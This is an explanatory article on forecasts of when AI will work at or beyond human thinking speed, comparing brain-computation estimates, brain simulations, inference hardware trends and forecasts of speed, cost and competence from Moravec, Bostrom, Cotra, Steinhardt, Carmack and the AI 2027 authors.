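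Cerebras also addresses communication by making a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, so most messages don't have to leave it. Other companies have moved in the same direction, according to 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a market survey from a Chinese business site. Nvidia bought Groq and plans to combine Groq's chips with its own, and Google has put more on-processor memory into its TPU 8i. d-Matrix advertises 2 milliseconds per token for a model with 70 billion weights, which would be 500 tokens per second.

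### Is serial speed near its ceiling?

Gwern argues that "no law of nature" makes human thought a speed limit, and that current systems are nowhere near the physical limits. The essay starts from a Cerebras system that ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. To go faster, Gwern suggests, engineers could train the model to reason in fewer words, give it a larger vocabulary so that one token covers more of a program, and merge layers so that fewer run in sequence. They could also build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits, so that they would not need loading, and run that chip at a higher clock speed with better cooling. Gwern would not be surprised if these changes together cut the task to about 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual reality headset takes to draw a new image.

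Gwern doubts anyone would need programs written that quickly, but thinks speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, especially in a contest. A stock trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing the opponent's move before completing its own.

The opposing argument is that serial speed is already close to its limit. Processor clock speeds rise slowly, so most new computing power comes from doing more operations side by side. This allows larger models and more copies, but it doesn't speed up steps that must happen in order. On this view, a model many generations from now would not think much faster than today's. Erdil's comparison of three generations of Nvidia chips supports this. The maximum speed for Llama 3 70B without drafting was 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and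 152 on the H100, a gain of only 45% over two generations.

The evidence so far supports a speed limit for ordinary hardware, but not for all hardware. The leading models now available on Cerebras hardware run several times as fast as Erdil's maximum for GPT-4, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed their size, and a smaller model would be faster on any chip. The remaining 150-fold speedup that Gwern describes is much more speculative. Some of the techniques it relies on, such as pruning a model and compressing its reasoning, could reduce the quality of the work, and nobody has shown that all the techniques can be combined.

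Even the lower ceiling, 200 tokens per second, is about 24 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. A model running at that speed would fall below real time only on tasks where it needs more than about 24 times as many tokens as a person.

### What has been growing

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. The index measures throughput rather than serial speed. It estimates how much work a chip can do for AI agents across all the requests it serves, relative to Nvidia's GB300.

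Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this measure, even though it can do only 2.5 times as many arithmetic operations per second. Much of the improvement comes from the connections between chips. GB300s connected in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical processors in groups of eight.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales and found that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips as well as improvements in each chip, so the 4.6-fold rise could mean 4.6 times as many copies running at the same speed.

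Higher throughput can still make fast service more common by making it cheaper. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack when both give each user 160 tokens per second. An operator could therefore serve up to 30 times as many users at that speed with the same electricity, though each user would get answers no sooner.

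## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

Decades before language models could write at human speed, forecasters tried to predict when a machine would think in real time. They estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, then extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year when a machine would match it. From then on, a computer could in principle do in one second what a brain does in one second. A computer with a hundredth of that power would need 100 seconds, which is a speed ratio of 0.01.

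### Moravec's estimate

The best-known estimate is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

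1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate instead assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Engineers had such programs for detecting edges, but not for reasoning or language.

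Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody has measured that efficiency, so the check is weak.

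In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He doubted that anyone would use them to imitate a person, since they cost tens of millions of dollars and millions of people were already available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

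Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they had changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second for the brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort spent on weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
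| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s, or about 2030 |

The last tenfold increase came mainly because Moravec switched from number of neurons to volume when scaling up from the retina to the brain, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A tenfold change has little effect on the forecast date as long as computing power grows exponentially. It shifts the date by 3.3 years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and by 5 years if it doubles every 18 months.

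### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate. For an upper one, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals at every connection between neurons, or synapse:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons often fire together to send one signal.

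The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. To reach the lower estimate, computers had to become 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) = 67 times faster. That takes log₂ 67, or about 6.1 doublings. At one doubling per year, the date is the beginning of 2004, which is the year Bostrom gave. His other dates are one or two years later than this calculation gives:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Bostrom's date | Calculated date |
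|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2004 | 2004 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2008 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 2015 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 2024 | 2022 |

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to similar machines. Bostrom treated software separately and offered a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012.

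The paper also contains an early version of the threshold thesis. Bostrom argued that once an AI reached human level, doubling the speed of its hardware would make it think twice as fast. After a few more doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, a mind that started at a thousandth of human speed would reach real time in 15 years and a thousand times human speed in another 15.

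This depends on processors becoming faster, not just more numerous. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's next supercomputer would rely on massive parallelism. He proposed reading Moore's law, the trend behind his forecast, as growth in computing power per dollar. On that reading, after the next doubling, the same money might buy two minds at the old speed instead of one at twice the speed.

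### What happened when machines reached these levels

The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. Bostrom reported in a later postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, well above the lower estimate. The American supercomputer Summit passed the upper estimate in 2018. China's LineShine, in use in 2026, has a peak speed of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 27 times the upper estimate.

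Prices also fell roughly as Moravec expected. Grace (2015) put the cost of a billion operations per second at about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's extended graph. An H100 now performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, and Erdil assumed that one rents for $2 an hour.

None of these machines began to think when it passed the mark, because an operation count measures only how fast a computer could run a program, and someone still has to write the program. Moravec's lower figure made that harder because it required programs that imitated large groups of neurons efficiently. Bostrom had pointed out that people might be unable to write such programs until they had built a whole artificial brain to study.

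Creating a mind can also take far more computing than running one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would have taken about 32 years to train it.

Memory was another problem for these forecasts. Moravec and Bostrom both observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. Since then, processing power has grown much faster than memory, and LineShine has only about 1/200 of a byte for each operation per second. A single H100 exceeds Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but it would take 1,250 of them to hold the 10¹⁴ bytes he estimated the brain stores.

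AI reached human speed at writing text in 2023, with fewer operations per second than Moravec estimated for the brain. If a forward pass takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, a model that writes at Steinhardt's human rate of 8.4 tokens per second uses roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second, a hundredth to a tenth of Moravec's estimate. A machine can therefore do some intellectual work in real time without matching the brain's operation count. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the models of that time could do only part of what a brain does.

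### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks nobody can use this method to predict when AGI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of only the first. The brain shows how much computation one product of evolution uses, but human engineers will build something very different.

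Yudkowsky compares the method to a forecast based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which a computer could first draw 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and he expects that engineers could build a mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire only about 200 times per second, though rare types reach 1,000, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate many slow processors, but the reverse isn't always true.

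Yudkowsky's main target was *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Unlike the older forecasts, it estimated the computing power needed to train a human-level system, not just to run it. Cotra based her estimates on several biological quantities, including the computation in a human brain and in all of evolution, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky replied that forecasters still didn't know that developers could "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result". He also found it suspicious that the date was 30 years away, since AI forecasts had long tended to predict dates about 30 years ahead.

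In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy treats the calculation as a soft upper bound on the date of human-level AI. He reasons that if developers could eventually build such a system by brute force, they will probably do so by the time they can afford it, unless they find a cheaper way sooner. He also defends Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which he thinks looks good compared with the common view at the time that such AI was nowhere close and not worth considering.

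Later evidence partly supports both sides. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, including the growth in spending on AI. Yudkowsky had expected models like GPT-3 to stop improving soon, but they kept getting better as developers added computing power. Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computation needed to train equally good models. She assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

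Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, a trillionfold increase takes 11.7 years instead of 21.6. When another analyst put the measured rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

The episode supports Karnofsky's view that such calculations are useful and Yudkowsky's view that they are imprecise. Cotra misjudged the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters couldn't graph. An operation count for the brain can therefore help set a rough bound, but it can't date real-time AI to within a decade.

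### Brain simulations

Researchers can directly measure how a brain simulation's speed compares with real time by dividing the computing time by the simulated time. This gives a slowdown factor, where 1 is real time. In 2013, for example, researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion neurons. The simulation took 40 minutes, a slowdown factor of 2,400.

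Later simulations have reached the size of the human brain. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a network with more than a third as many neurons as the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The researchers who built it predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to simulate a whole brain of such neurons. The largest simulation so far, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), had 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain.

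| Simulation | Neurons | Level of detail | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical sheet | 6.04 billion | Simple spiking neurons arranged in layers | K computer |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | Simplified neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | Biophysically detailed neurons, 26 billion synapses | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | Each neuron a single point, 100 trillion fixed synapses | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

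Simulating neurons in more detail takes more computing power. CerebroSim has almost 10,000 times as many neurons as the more detailed mouse simulation but ran on about an eighth as many nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. In its tests, the calculations took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. Feng and colleagues don't report how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so their results show how large a brain the machine can simulate but not how close the simulation comes to real time.

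Operation counts are a poor guide to speed. CerebroSim performed 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, only about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Neurons communicate in short bursts called spikes, and each spike can affect thousands of neurons elsewhere in the machine. The average message was only 357 bytes, while the machine's network works best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Processors also have to fetch data from scattered places in memory, then do little arithmetic with it.

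A simulation advances in small time steps, and the spikes from one step affect later ones. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, real time requires 10,000 steps per second, so the machine has only 0.1 milliseconds to finish each step's calculations and deliver any urgent spikes. Feng and colleagues' model included the brain's own signal delays. A spike took an average of about 76 steps to reach its target, so the software could often send it while the processors did other work.

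Adding nodes speeds up a simulation until communication between them becomes the bottleneck. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain version ran about 3.8 times as fast. But when Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain and doubled the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432, it ran only about 1.5 times as fast, because the processors had too little computation to do while waiting for data. Brain simulations therefore have the same limit as language models, where extra chips eventually add more communication time than they save in computation.

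### When a human brain could run in real time

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes as the original brain. It estimates that running a mouse brain in real time takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, as many as Moravec allowed for a human brain. The report allows 300,000 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron, compared with Moravec's 1,000, mostly because it assumes a more detailed model.

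If human neurons took as much computing power to simulate as mouse neurons, simulating all 86 billion would take between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. LineShine's peak speed is at least eight times that. Simulating neurons in more detail would take much more computing power. In 2005 Bostrom estimated about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain by scaling up the Blue Brain project's goal of simulating 10,000 realistically shaped neurons in real time. His figure covers only about 10 billion neurons, roughly the number in the cortex, and 100 billion would take ten times as much.

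Memory and communication between chips are now bigger hardware problems than processing power, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. One modern chip can do the arithmetic to simulate a mouse brain, but the simulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has at most 0.288. Several chips together have enough memory, but they must then exchange spikes quickly enough. The same estimates imply that simulating a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes.

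The shortage of data is more fundamental. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see every synapse is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked the wiring of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors in this sample, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that checking a whole brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours. AI is quickly reducing that labor, but a wiring diagram still doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

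CerebroSim works around this by generating its connections at random, using brain scans to set how likely each region is to connect to another. Its synapses also never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too weak to model learning across the whole brain. Even if it ran in real time (a slowdown factor of 1), the simulated brain could not form lasting memories by changing its synapses.

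Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* extends the trends in supercomputers, brain mapping and recordings of brain activity, and estimates that researchers could simulate a whole mouse brain at the level of cells around 2034, a marmoset's around 2044 and a human's later still. CerebroSim reached the human number of neurons well before these dates, but without the biological data on which they depend.

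Neuroscientists expect a longer wait for a true emulation. In a survey reported in *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human brain emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. For a mouse, the 50% date was 2065. Respondents estimated only when an emulation would exist, and the first one might run far slower than a living brain. The forecasts are also about copying a brain, which developers don't need to do to build an AI that works at human speed.

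## Forecasts based on running large AI models

Newer forecasts start from the large AI models that companies already run, instead of from the brain. They predict how fast one copy of a model will work, how much an hour of its work will cost, and when it will be competent enough to replace a person.

### Speed

Steinhardt made the clearest forecast of speed in his 2023 essay. His median was that models in 2030 would produce words at 5 times the human rate of thought, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Taking the human rate as 8.4 tokens per second, the median is:

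5 × 8.4 = 42 tokens per second

Speeds range from about 4 to 168 tokens per second. Steinhardt expected commercial pressure to keep raising them, but he thought the practical benefits would diminish at around five times human speed.

The leading models passed 42 tokens per second more than three years earlier than Steinhardt forecast. GPT-6 Astra writes 45 to 49 tokens per second, and Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103. Fable 5.2's fast mode and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast exceed the top of Steinhardt's range. Customers pay double for the fast mode, so they still value extra speed well above five times human speed. One likely reason is that current models do hidden reasoning, which the models of early 2023 did not. GPT-6 Astra averages 52,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, which would take about 21 minutes at 42 tokens per second.

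Steinhardt also forecast total output. He reasoned that a company that has just trained a model can run many copies of it on the same chips. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes. At one token per pass and a human speed of 8.4 tokens per second, that is about 3,400 years of thought, or 3,400 copies running for a year. For 2030 he predicted 1.8 million years of thought, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The number grows because developers train on more data, which increases the computation needed for training but not for each forward pass. Developers of the leading models don't publish the figures needed to check this forecast.

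Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a higher range of speeds in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a "powerful AI" that would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, would run in millions of copies, and could arrive as early as 2026. Converted by word count, his range is 84 to 840 tokens per second. Fable 5.2 and Ultrafast fall within that range, while GPT-6 Astra in ordinary service falls below it.

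The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how many AI copies a fictional company called OpenBrain runs and how fast they work. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is the output of 1.5 million such coders at normal speed, or 7.5 per copy. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, running at 50 times human speed, so each copy does almost a year of human thinking every week.

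Thirty times human speed is 252 tokens per second, which Fable 5.2's fast mode can already reach. Fifty times is 420, which Ultrafast can reach. Running 200,000 copies that fast is harder. In the MLCommons test described earlier, one rack handled 1,536 requests at once at 31.9 tokens per second each, or about 4 times human speed. If Agent-3 needed as much computing power per copy as the model in that test, 200,000 copies would need about 130 racks at that speed. At 160.9 tokens per second, or 19 times human speed, the rack handled only five requests at once, so 200,000 copies would need 40,000 racks with 2.9 million chips. That is probably an overestimate, since the rack may have had capacity to spare, but a company clearly can't run as many copies on the same hardware if it wants them to be faster.

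### Cost

In his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack predicted that a human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he doubted that a model would need a weight for each one, because programs could already imitate some of the brain's sensory processing using fewer weights than the brain uses synapses. He said the same GPUs might run a "clan" of 128 copies at once.

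Carmack guessed that such a system might cost $1,000 an hour at first, so only businesses would use it, for example to help with a major strategic decision. He was "completely confident" that the cost would then fall by a factor of 1,000 over a couple of decades. At $1 an hour, a person could have an entourage of AI assistants. A thousandfold fall over 20 years means the cost halves about every two years. Carmack expected the fall to come from better chip packaging and designs suited to AI, not necessarily from general progress in computing.

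Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, were much more pessimistic. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They took human labor to cost $25 an hour, and gave a 16% chance that an AGI able to do nearly all valuable work would cost less than that to run by 2043. This estimate assumed that developers had already worked out how to build and train it.

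Their estimate of the computation required starts from Cotra's figure for the brain of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra counted one operation each time a synapse fires, with 10¹⁵ synapses firing about once a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made two corrections:

- **Complexity.** They multiplied by 1,000 because a real neuron is much more complex than a "neuron" in an artificial network. In one experiment, researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one.
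- **Frequency.** They multiplied by 100 because a neuron also computes when it "decides" not to fire, and it can fire about 100 times a second.

This gives 10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 100 = 10²⁰ operations per second. Cotra often used 10¹⁶ to be safe, which gives 10²¹. They assumed that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, so running the AGI in 2023 would have cost:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ × $2.50 = $250,000 per hour

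At 10²¹ operations per second, it would have cost $2.5 million. The cost therefore had to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25, and further to leave money for training and robot bodies.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better hardware to provide only a small part of this. Chips had been improving by about 27% a year in operations per dollar, which would make them about 38 times better in 15 years, leaving five years for mass production. They settled on a range of 10 to 100 times because chipmakers expected progress to slow. The rest would have to come from an AGI that needed far less computation than their figure for the brain. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than that figure, and combined the two ranges to get 16%.

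The 16% is one of ten probabilities that they multiplied together to get 0.4%. The others include a 40% chance that developers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people and a 60% chance of cheap, good robots.

The brain's operation count may be a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs, which was also Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's report. A 2023 model that wrote at human speed used roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second. That is at least ten million times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure for the brain, and well below the range to which they gave 80% probability. A model ten times as large that wrote 100 tokens per second would use up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cost $2.50 an hour at their prices.

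Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain because they saw no better starting point, though they wrote that an AGI might differ from a human as much as an airplane differs from a bird. The models of 2023 fell far short of doing nearly all valuable work, and the missing abilities might require much more computation. The choice of starting point greatly affects the estimated cost. If an AGI needs only Cotra's 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten H100s could have run it for $25 an hour in 2023, had anyone known how to build it.

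Their hardware forecast was also based only on arithmetic speed. On the Epoch AI index described earlier, the capacity of Nvidia's chips for running AI agents has grown much faster than their arithmetic speed. Newer chips cost more, so the gain per dollar is smaller, but arithmetic speed alone still understates how much cheaper running a model has become.

### What an hour of AI work costs

The cost of an hour of human-equivalent work depends on speed as well as on the price of hardware:

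cost per human-equivalent hour = cost of running one copy for an hour ÷ speed ratio

In Erdil's balanced setup, GPT-4 writes 61 tokens per second at $4.53 per million tokens. A copy running continuously produces about 220,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $1. If it works as fast as a person, an hour of human-equivalent work also costs about $1, the price that Carmack expected in about the 2040s. At a twenty-fifth of human speed, the same work would cost about $25.

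This leaves out the cost of reading prompts, which can be large for an agent that rereads a long document at every step, and the wages of people who check the work. Newer models may also cost more to run. But even at ten times the price, a model working in real time would cost $10 per human-equivalent hour, below the $25 threshold.

By the same formula, slow AI tends to be expensive. If the scientist-machine, with its speed ratio of 1/720, cost $1 an hour to run, each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $720. Carmack described a more extreme case, an AGI spread across a million phones instead of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse. He thought the slow connections between phones might reduce it to a thousandth of the speed. It would then take a billion phone-hours to do what the GPUs did in one hour.

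Costs have already fallen below both thresholds for work that existing models can do, but both forecasts were about a system that could do far more. Carmack meant a human-level AGI, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included physical work, so their forecast remains open until 2043.

### Competence

In the interview, Carmack also put the chance that AGI would show "signs of life" by about 2030 at 55 or 60%, up from his earlier estimate of 50%. By "signs of life" he meant a system comparable to a toddler with a learning disability, one that could enjoy a favorite TV show or video game and learn in a recognizably human way. He thought engineers and teachers could develop it from there.

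Carmack's forecast could turn out wrong even though AI has become more useful by late 2026 than he expected. Models are now far beyond a toddler at most intellectual work, but that was not quite his test. He complained that the models of 2022 took an input and returned an output without any lifelong learning. The *Earthborne Rangers* agents, which struggled to improve over ten games, still had much the same weakness.

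AI has reached some levels of competence earlier than forecast. Steinhardt's essay cites a 2023 forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people. The median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. Google DeepMind's system reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to run machine learning experiments and write up the results, while people chose the experiments and judged the findings. He guessed that a model could do several days' worth of human work before a person had to correct it. A model working at five times human speed would reach that point in several hours, so faster models would need more frequent attention unless they also became more reliable.

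The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times. In the scenario, developers create a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

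Later forecasts use slightly different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
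|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| July 2025 | Superhuman coder | The authors' model moves its median back by 1.5 years |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
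| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors expect it in 2027 |

The April 2026 change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had scored their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

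In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simple method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help. They assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

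Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess (the uplift minus 1). The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes about 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would reach 20 in November 2027.

The weakest input is the present uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a survey in which Anthropic employees put it at 4, and a METR study that measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. The employees may have overestimated how much AI helped them. An uplift of 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's date to about May 2029.

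The forecasts changed again in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Their new extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

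Cotra (2026), whose earlier forecast had been too slow, reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result in detail. The estimate is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but a figure near the bottom of METR's range would remove most of the case for the November revision.

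### Laboratories' target dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it may miss this date. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but puts the chance that it comes true at about 6%.

Anthropic has also defined a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which requires AI to raise overall progress to twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has.

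A target shows what a company is trying to do, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no stake in the result. These targets also don't include a speed. A company might prefer a superhuman AI researcher to its human staff even if each copy worked at half human speed, as long as the company could run enough copies. So meeting the March 2028 target would not show that AI research runs in real time.

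### Comparing the forecasts

The forecasts of speed and cost have mostly come true early, but the most ambitious forecasts of competence are still unresolved. Several services already run at speeds within Amodei's range, but Lifland and colleagues think AI that can automate all white-collar work is still to come. Models became available at Carmack's price of $1 an hour well before he forecast, though they don't yet learn in the way he wanted.

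Developers can also let a model reason for longer, which makes it more competent but delays its answer. A forecaster could therefore predict a model's output speed exactly and still be wrong about how soon it finishes the work.

| Forecast | Quantity | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Speed | 5 times human speed in 2030 | Passed; leading models write at 5 to 12 times human speed |
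| Amodei, 2024 | Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed, possibly by 2026 | Reached by Fable 5.2 and paid fast services |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Speed | 30 times human speed in March 2027, 50 times in September | Paid services reach both by word count |
| Carmack, 2022 | Cost | $1,000 an hour at first, then $1 after a couple of decades | About $1 for GPT-4 at human speed; open for human-level AGI |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Cost | 16% chance of less than $25 an hour by 2043 | Met for work that models can do in real time; open for nearly all work |
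| Carmack, 2022 | Competence | 55 to 60% chance of "signs of life" by about 2030 | Open; learning from experience is still weak |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Competence | Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2028 | Gold-medal score reached in 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Competence | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic | Competence | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Open, with a few months left |
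| OpenAI | Competence | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |
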